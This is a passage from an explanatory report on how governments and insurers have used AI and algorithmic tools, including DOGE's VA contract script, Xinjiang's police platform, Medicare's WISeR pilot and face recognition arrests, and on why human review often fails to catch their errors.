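McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on July 6. A month later, McMahon ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026.

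Recipients learned how DOGE had chosen their grants for termination only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants were chosen. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. People who lose a benefit or are turned down for a job seldom have the backing of national associations, and many would have been unable to sue.

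### The veterans' contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and buys everything from medical equipment to internet access from private companies. In February 2025 an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. ProPublica obtained the list produced by software from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and interviewed Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the software. He had no background in health care or government. He started on March 17 and had a first version, written partly with AI, working the next day.

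Lavingia's script used an OpenAI model in two passes. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. He instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark as munchable various "soft services" and work that VA staff could do themselves.

In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, which often contain little more than a summary. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica reported that experts were puzzled by the limit because OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

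The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or over $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. The extraction was unnecessary because public databases already listed the correct values.

Its judgements about what the VA needed were also poor. It marked internet service for VA offices as munchable on the grounds that connectivity was too far removed from clinical care. Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every field for this contract as "not found". It then assumed the contract was for administrative support and marked it munchable for lack of evidence that it was medical.

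The instructions encouraged the model to flag too many contracts. ProPublica found that every clarification made after earlier errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few. Lavingia thought one set of additions probably came after a colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. Developers who correct only missed targets will tend to get more false positives, whichever model they use.

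### "Do not drive into the lake"

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," and compared the script to a satnav that directs a driver into a lake. He said that he gave his list to VA employees, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

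This is a better defence than the one the government offered for the humanities grants, where the men who used ChatGPT also overruled the agency's chair. The evidence that the script caused cancellations is also limited. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, or about 1.2%. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts overall, or about 0.8%. ProPublica's count is a minimum because the VA would not publish a full list, but on these figures, flagged contracts were not clearly much more likely to be cancelled than others.

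The cancelled contracts included maintenance for a gene sequencer used in cancer research and the analysis of blood samples for a VA study. ProPublica could not establish who had made the final decisions or how the list had affected them. A reviewer might have had good reasons to end these contracts, or might have trusted the label, since people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

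The review's success would have depended on what reviewers had time to find out. An employee can correct a contract's value in a minute by looking it up, but deciding whether a hospital can do without a service means asking the people who use it. VA staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to respond when DOGE targeted contracts earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. If the same conditions applied to Lavingia's list, the review could have caught the misread numbers but missed many of the bad judgements.

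### Would a 2026 model have done better?

Language models improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, so newer models no longer make some of these errors. Other errors came from what people asked the model to do or failed to give it.

| Error | Would a current model avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Misreading a contract's value | Usually, if it had the full and current contract |
| Judging a contract by its first pages | Only if the script supplied the rest |
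| Marking the ceiling lifts munchable with no information | Probably, if it could answer "cannot tell" |
| Treating internet service as dispensable | Perhaps, but the instructions pointed the other way |
| Assuming VA staff could take over a service | No, unless it knew about the agency's staffing |
| Linking concert recordings to DEI | Probably, if it had a sensible definition |
| Flagging a project because it concerned Chinese Americans | Not reliably, because the request invited it |
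| Cancelling grants without legal authority | No |

The $34 million contracts show the model's weakness most clearly. A current model can read a long contract and would be much less likely to pick the wrong number from it. It would still report an outdated value if given an outdated contract, and looking up the value in the government's database would remain cheaper and more accurate.

The staffing error would be harder to fix. The model marked more than 500 contracts munchable because it judged that VA employees could easily do the work. But the VA had a hiring freeze, and officials aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. No model could have learned this from the contracts alone. A current model might find it in other records, but somebody would have to give it access to them and ask it to consider whether the VA had the staff to do the work.

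Judging whether prices are "reasonable" raises a similar difficulty. Lavingia's instructions referred to reasonable prices without giving the model any prices for comparison. Waldo Jaquith, who formerly oversaw technology contracts at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that even people find this judgement hard. A better model with good market data could help, but much of the improvement would come from the data.

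A stronger model would probably have dropped several of the strange DEI answers, but Fox's own definition was also very broad. Asked how he decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender." The Dutch house in Albany and the laws of ancient Rome might both fit that definition, since each belongs to a particular culture. Even a model that applied it perfectly could therefore have given some of the answers that McMahon found absurd. Writing down a definition first would have let people at the agency see that it covered much of the humanities.

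A current model with access to the NEH's founding law might also have raised the legal problem, which is that Congress told the agency to support work on minority cultures and gave only the chair authority over its grants. But Fox's format allowed only a yes or no and a few words of explanation, which left little room for a warning. DOGE had also overruled the acting chair, so it probably would not have listened to software. A more capable model does not remove the problem if people ignore its warnings, whether by mistake or on purpose.

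### A better task for a language model

Language models are most useful to an agency when the answer is in the text and somebody can check it. A model could compare the stated values of 76,000 contracts with the public database and list the mismatches for staff. But contracts, like the Dutch registers used to predict births, leave out important facts, and no model can determine from a contract how much losing the service would harm a hospital.

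The VA has also considered using AI for disability claims, which matter much more to individual veterans. In March 2025 a senior official emailed DOGE that the department received over 2 million claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide each one. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3% of recent claims. The official wanted to raise that share to 30% and eventually have only the most complex claims take longer. The potential benefit is large, because a veteran with a valid claim may go without money they are owed for those four months. But the email, as ProPublica quotes it, gave the pilot's speed and no figure for how many of the faster decisions were right.

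Disability claims suit a language model better than the grants or the contracts did. The law sets out who is eligible, much of the evidence is in the file, and the department has authority to decide. Missing medical records would still cause errors, and a wrong refusal could cost a veteran years of income. The department could still speed up much of the work by letting software approve the clearest claims and having a person decide every claim that might be refused. Some approvals would be mistaken and cost the department money, but no veteran would lose a payment because a model misread a file.

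## What do bad intentions and bad incentives add?

Letting software approve disability claims but leaving refusals to people would protect veterans if the department wants to pay valid claims. An operator that gains from refusals has less reason to look for mistaken ones. Most of the harm described so far began with people who believed that a faulty system worked, but an operator that benefits from the faults can keep using the system without believing that it works.

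The cases range roughly from honest error, through indifference and profit, to deliberate harm. Wisconsin's education department gained nothing when its dropout scores overstated students' risk. Australian officials showed indifference when they kept averaging incomes despite years of warnings about Robodebt. Some operators make money from mistakes, whether or not they planned to. Governments that use software for repression mean to harm the people it selects.

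### The police platform in Xinjiang

The Chinese government describes its campaign in Xinjiang, a region in the north-west, as a response to terrorism. There had been real violence. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) recounts riots in 2009 in which nearly 200 people died, most of them from China's Han majority, and attacks from 2013 onwards in which Uyghurs killed dozens of civilians. But the campaign reached far beyond the people connected with these events. In late 2016 the government began detaining Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims on a huge scale. By credible estimates, up to a million of the region's 13 million were held in "political education" camps.

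Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data about residents and sends officers to investigate people it flags. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what they found in the code.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some types concerned religion, such as people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Others covered people who had stopped using a smartphone, used an "abnormal" amount of electricity or seldom used their front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. Other alerts involved checking whether the person buying petrol for a car was its registered owner, or sent officers to question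 someone because a relative had a new phone number.

The state-owned company behind the platform announced in 2016 that it would build a system to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work by simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate the driver". Its researchers saw the app but not the central system, which may use more advanced methods.

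After an alert, an officer would usually question the person, often search their phone, and report whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognised someone at a checkpoint, the app could also show officers an instruction to hold the person for interrogation or arrest them at once. One man set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after police released him from detention, and officers advised him to avoid public places. Another man had WhatsApp on his phone, which his wife said came preinstalled on phones in the country where he lived. She sent the police a receipt when they asked for one, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

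The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a secret bulletin leaked to ICIJ, shows how often a flag led to detention. It reports that in one week of June 2017, the platform gave officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| What happened to them | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
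| Officials could not detain them yet | 5,508 |
| Placed under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 |

Nearly two thirds of the people named went to the camps within days, 22 times as many as the police detained for a suspected crime. The four categories cover about 98% of the names, and none is for people officials had checked and cleared.

A second leak gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. The vast majority were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10%, but did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. One woman,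 flagged for "links to sensitive countries", had received four calls from a foreign number, and when the researchers rang it they reached her sister.

China's government rejects these accounts. Its embassy in London called the documents leaked to ICIJ "pure fabrication and fake news", although a specialist in classified Chinese documents judged them authentic. The embassy said that there were no detention camps, only vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism, and that trainees kept their personal freedom. It added that Xinjiang had had no terrorist incidents in three years. *Slanderer Adrian Zenz's Xinjiang-related Fallacies Versus the Truth* (2021), published by the state news agency Xinhua, defends the use of big data as common international practice and maintains that the measures target no ethnic group, respect privacy and have public support.

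Some of this fits the evidence. Most of the app's criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform seems to have collected data on everyone in the region. But Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list was Uyghur, while Uyghurs make up 80% of the area's residents. WorldECR (2024) reported that the UN human rights office was still in talks with China about Xinjiang in 2024 and said it understood that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place".

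### How a poor predictor can be useful

Chinese officials have said that their systems target terrorists "with precision". That cannot be true of the camps on any plausible base rate of terrorism. If one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims was planning violence, that would be 1,300 people. Even if a million detainees included all of them, the other 998,700 would not have been planning violence.

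The absence of attacks, if the embassy was right about it, does not show that the predictions worked, because attacks could fall sharply even if the software had no ability to identify terrorists. A government that locked up a million of those 13 million people at random would catch about one in 13 of any attackers and would frighten many of the rest.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that every locality had arrest quotas. According to the official, officers first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or took part in riots, but later arrested people "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. A system that flags harmless people can help officers meet a quota as well as an accurate one can, or better, because there are far more harmless people to flag.

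Errors can also help a government that wants to be feared. When a phone call from a sister may be enough to get someone arrested, even people who plan no violence have to guess what is safe and give up much that is legal. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that people are afraid partly because "you don't know when you're not OK". One former resident said people did not know whether the apps and websites on their phones were unlawful. Many others avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours.

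The platform also gives officials a pretext. "The system flagged her" sounds more objective than "we suspect her because she is Uyghur", even when the flag comes from a crude rule that officials wrote. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, called predictive policing in Xinjiang "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression.

It is hard to know how much of the randomness anyone intended. Some of it came from ordinary overwork. The same official said that exhausted colleagues later rushed their checks and cleared people. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields, and record that all was well as soon as he said yes. But the government didn't have to plan the errors to benefit from the fear they caused. Better software would not have protected the woman with the sister abroad, because the platform had accurately measured what officials asked it to. It had timed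 her four calls to the second, and officials used that record to detain her.

### Paying contractors from what they refuse

A company can benefit from errors without wanting to hurt anyone. In January 2026 the US Medicare programme began a six-year pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in these states who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments have to ask first. Private health insurers often require this prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare rarely does. Six technology companies, one per state, review the requests with the help of AI.

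Medicare pays these contractors a percentage of the spending they avert, so they earn money when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson (2026) points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that Medicare instead reimburses its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

The pilot has safeguards against wrongful denials. A human clinician must review every denial, and the contractor loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal. Medicare also lowers the pay of contractors with poor scores for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found that a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%.

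A made-up example shows how weak that penalty is. Two contractors each receive 1,000 requests for a $5,000 treatment, of which 100 are unnecessary, and each contractor earns 10% of the spending it prevents. The careful contractor refuses only the unnecessary requests. The aggressive one also refuses 200 patients who need the treatment, and a tenth of those patients appeal and win.

| | Careful contractor | Aggressive contractor |
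|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 100 | 300 |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 0 | 20 |
| Averted spending | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Payment before quality cut | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Cut for low quality | None | 10% |
| Final payment | $50,000 | $126,000 |

The aggressive contractor earns two and a half times as much. To remove the advantage, Medicare would have to cut that contractor's payment by 64%, not 10%. This calculation leaves out the cost of handling appeals and the risk of losing the contract, which Medicare can end over improper denials. That risk may matter more to a company than the quality score, but only if Medicare can tell which denials were improper.

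The released records show that two of the contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. Medicare chose treatments that it thought doctors overused, so even a good reviewer might refuse many requests, and these figures alone don't show wrongdoing. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the refusals to estimate how many patients lost care they needed.

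The evidence of delay is clearer. Medicare expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Ohio care providers who were surveyed described patients in severe pain, some of them crying, while they waited for a decision. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

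Much of this may have come from haste. Medicare launched the pilot six months after announcing it, although care providers and one of the contractors had warned that this was too soon. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told Medicare that its software would not be complete or fully tested in time. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a sensible fallback, since Medicare would bear the cost of the unfinished system instead of patients. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the idea that contractors simply wanted as many denials as possible. But patients in Ohio still faced long waits, so the plan did not protect them from the rushed start.

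*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of over 800 pages in October. Hanson describes letters from that release in which Medicare challenged four of the six contractors within three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Medicare questioned Virtix about "denial patterns" and blank or incomplete letters, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay after its online portal missed a second deadline. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

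### Medicare's case for the pilot

Medicare cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. The most striking example among the WISeR treatments is skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. KFF, a health policy research group, calculates in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) that traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Government inspectors had found unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

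KFF expects the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year. About 207,500 people in the six states received one of the treatments in 2024, roughly 3% of those with traditional Medicare there. Doctors with high approval rates may also become exempt from requesting approval.

The same analysis weakens the argument for using the contractors to control this waste. Higher prices caused most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes, and reviewing whether a patient needs a product does not lower its price. In January 2026 Medicare separately set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre, down from an average of $1,470. It expects this change, which requires no AI and does not make patients wait for permission, to cut spending on the products by nearly 90%.

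Most patients who now need approval want treatments other than skin substitutes. Nationally, 86% of the people who received a WISeR treatment in 2024 had orthopaedic pain treatment, such as a spinal injection, and only 9% had skin substitutes. Spending on WISeR treatments other than skin substitutes had grown by 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Medicare's overall spending on outpatient and doctors' services. Some of that care may still be unnecessary, but the dramatic waste that helps to justify the pilot is mostly in skin substitutes, which few of these patients are waiting for.

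The pilot could do more harm if Medicare extended it. EFF found a planning document from June 2025 that listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A delay of even a few days in any of these could be dangerous. The pilot was still running in early December 2026.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In WISeR the incentive is written into the contract, but nobody has shown that a company deliberately refused care it knew patients needed. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleges something closer to that. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays these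 plans a set amount for each member, so a shorter stay saves the insurer money.

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, families of patients who had died allege that the company used the tool's estimates to override doctors and end payments too early. They also allege that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. According to the complaint, over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and the company knew that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

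UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, which it says it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. None of the allegations has been proved.

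The complaint goes too far in calling the 90% figure the tool's error rate. By the families' own numbers, of every 10,000 people refused payment, 20 appeal and about 18 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 refusals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. If the figures are right, though, appeals do little to reduce the financial incentive to refuse payment. An insurer that gave way on every appeal would still keep the savings from 99.8% of its refusals, including the wrong ones.

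The case may produce better evidence. In 2026 the court issued an order on discovery, the stage where each side must give the other relevant documents. Records of how often staff departed from the tool's estimate, and what happened to those who did, would help show whether the estimate was a guide or a target. This could matter well beyond UnitedHealth, since KFF notes that several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over AI tools and denials.

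### Separating intent from error

Few operators write down that they want a system to make mistakes, so outsiders have to infer intent from how the system fails and how the operator responds. Four questions help them do this.

| | Xinjiang platform | WISeR | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do mistakes run one way? | Mostly towards detention | Not known | Yes, the families allege |
| Which mistakes does the operator correct? | People it failed to detain | Delays and some doubtful denials | Denials reversed on appeal |
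| Who gains from a mistake? | Officials with quotas, and a state that wants fear | The contractor, unless the patient appeals and wins | The insurer, unless the patient appeals and wins |
| What did the operator do once told? | Called the evidence fabricated | Kept the launch date, then demanded fixes | Denied that the tool makes decisions |

Errors that all go in the same direction are a reason for suspicion, but they can have an innocent cause. Averaging a year's income, for example, tends to inflate welfare debts through arithmetic alone. An operator may also have a good reason to prefer one kind of error, as a hospital does when it would rather test ten healthy patients than miss one with cancer. The operator should be able to defend that preference to the people it harms. To judge whether it can, reviewers need to check approvals as well as refusals. A review of refusals alone can only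 find people who were wrongly turned down, so it would make any system look biased against applicants.

The operator's choice of which errors to correct reveals more, because it is deliberate. The June 2017 bulletin lists six problems with the platform's results in Xinjiang, including people who had moved away, people using someone else's identity card, and dead people whose documents were still in use. All six concern people whom officials could not find, identify or easily deal with. The bulletin calls those who were hard to check "risks within risks" and orders a more thorough search. It lets public officials clear up a false alarm with their employer and sign a guarantee, but it makes no allowance for the possibility that the platform wrongly flagged anyone else.

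Carelessness can also lead people to correct errors in only one direction. This may have happened when the engineer behind the veterans' contracts script fixed only its missed targets. In WISeR, by contrast, Medicare questioned a contractor's pattern of denials within three months, which is some evidence that Medicare does not see every refusal as a success, whatever its contractors want.

Knowing who gains from a decision can show where to look for bad faith, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Every insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, even when the refusal is correct. The effect of the incentive is easier to test than anyone's motives. Medicare could send the same sample of requests to a WISeR contractor and to reviewers who receive a fixed fee. If the contractor refused many more requests, and independent doctors agreed with the fixed-fee reviewers, the payment scheme would be the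 likely cause, even if every employee had acted in good faith. Medicare could then fix the problem by changing how it pays, without having to prove bad faith.

The operator's response to a warning is usually the best evidence of the four, because it bears most directly on what the operator knew. Overreach becomes misuse once an agency has good evidence that its system is wrong and carries on unchanged. A few anecdotes from a critic may not be enough, since an operator may honestly disbelieve them. Operators can also avoid learning the truth by never checking their refusals or by leaving critical advice unfinished. To avoid rewarding this, courts and regulators should ask what an agency could have found out cheaply, as well as what it knew. For example, a contractor that makes thousands of refusals a month could pay independent doctors to re-examine a hundred of them. If it profits from refusals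 and has never done so, ignorance is a poor excuse.

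## Why do human reviewers miss the errors?

When critics find fault with a decision system, the institution that runs it often replies that a person makes the final decision. The VA gave this answer about its contracts, and Medicare requires a clinician to review every denial in the WISeR pilot. This is a good answer if the reviewer is likely to notice a mistake and free to correct it. Some reviewers have caught and corrected mistakes, but others have approved errors that a phone call would have exposed.

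### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the software raised no alarm, and commission errors, where someone follows the software's wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure commission errors. Researchers ask people to judge a case alone, then show them the software's answer and count how often a wrong answer makes them abandon a correct judgement.

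The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites some experiments in which people relied on software more when rushed, and others in which they relied on it less.

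A reviewer who sees only a score can't tell what produced it, so many policies call for software to explain its outputs. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions well. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

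At some agencies, overriding the software also takes more work than accepting its output, because the reviewer may have to write a justification or ask a supervisor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Requiring reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the software probably increases this bias.

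Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence in four others. Those four studies all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Of the nine that did show evidence of bias, five used paid online workers for tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers earn more by finishing quickly.

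People can also trust software too little, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Green cites evidence from several parts of the US that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. So a reviewer who often disagrees with the software may not be correcting its errors.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

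Automation bias affects people who have a chance to check a system's output, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, barely had one. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PXDX system used a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor signed the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

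The table shows how much work a real review would have taken, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

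Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna added that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, but a rejected claim can still leave the patient with the bill.

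Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PXDX list, made a stronger case for it, saying that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. A good list might make fewer mistakes than a tired doctor, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing and patients depend entirely on the list being right.

The list was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 blood test, although the test had confirmed the diagnosis. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients reach an independent review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PXDX refusal.

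The cost of proper reviews had protected patients with small claims. A conventional refusal could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claim was often cheaper. Batch signing removed this reason for restraint, as automation had in Robodebt. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

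### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, and many departments tell officers to treat these only as leads. In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match. By June, the number of known cases was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because people can't report a false match they never hear about. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police run.

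In many of these cases, a simple check would have raised doubts.

| Person arrested | Date | What police overlooked or did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where the crimes took place |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | He lived over 300 miles away, and the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant involved |
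| Trevis Williams | April 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | She lived in Tennessee, and the crime was in North Dakota |

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her lawsuit, filed in September 2026, seeks $10 million. It alleges that Fargo police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

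Dillon is also suing. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that officers "built a case to confirm" the match instead of testing it. According to the ACLU, they did not tell the court that a search of licence plate records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

Police often sought a second opinion from a witness, but it was not independent of the software's match. In at least seven cases, they showed witnesses a set of photographs that included the person the software had picked. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. If police find a suspect through a fingerprint, a strong resemblance is good additional evidence. But a database of 10 million photographs would contain about 100 such lookalikes, and the software is designed to find them. If a witness then picks the lookalike from a set of less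 similar faces, this mostly confirms that the software found a similar face.

Reviewers may also not know that a match came from software. In the case against Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, a bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, one of whom ran a face recognition search. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already under investigation in the first county. To them, the match would have looked like a human identification backed by another police investigation.

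A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 suggests that these failures are not confined to a few careless departments. Biometric Update reports that 23 departments gave the newspaper records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated matches. Fifteen of them had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments were breaking their own rules, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the investigation. The newspaper counted departments rather than arrests, so these figures don't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence.

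Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a policy of treating matches only as leads. A detective there allegedly relied on a match alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster, though Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

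### Who takes the blame?

The first of these arrests to become public was Robert Williams's, by Detroit police in January 2020. All three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." He noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

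The officers had done a poor job, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. A department can use a tool with that error rate to generate leads only if it makes sure that officers discard the 24 wrong answers in every 25.

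Green draws on Elish (2019), who observed that people tend to blame a technical failure on the nearest human operator, even when more powerful institutions designed the system and set the conditions of work. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A Cigna doctor with 121,000 claims to sign would fit the description well, because the doctor's name is on the letter but someone else designed the list and the scorecard.

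Green also examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction an agency may be able to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 rely on officials' freedom to disagree with the software. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none gives a standard for what counts.

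Green argues that such policies can do harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS but let judges consult it at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate even if a judge makes the final decision.

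It is harder to show that oversight policies generally keep bad tools in use. Officials often cite human discretion to defend an algorithm, but they might have kept it anyway. The claim is most convincing for *Loomis*, where the court made discretion a condition of using the score. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before they use a tool. He does not want to remove human reviewers.

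### When reviewers caught the errors

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 to consider. The fault sometimes made the tool read a family's history as zeros, so the score staff saw could be too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown.

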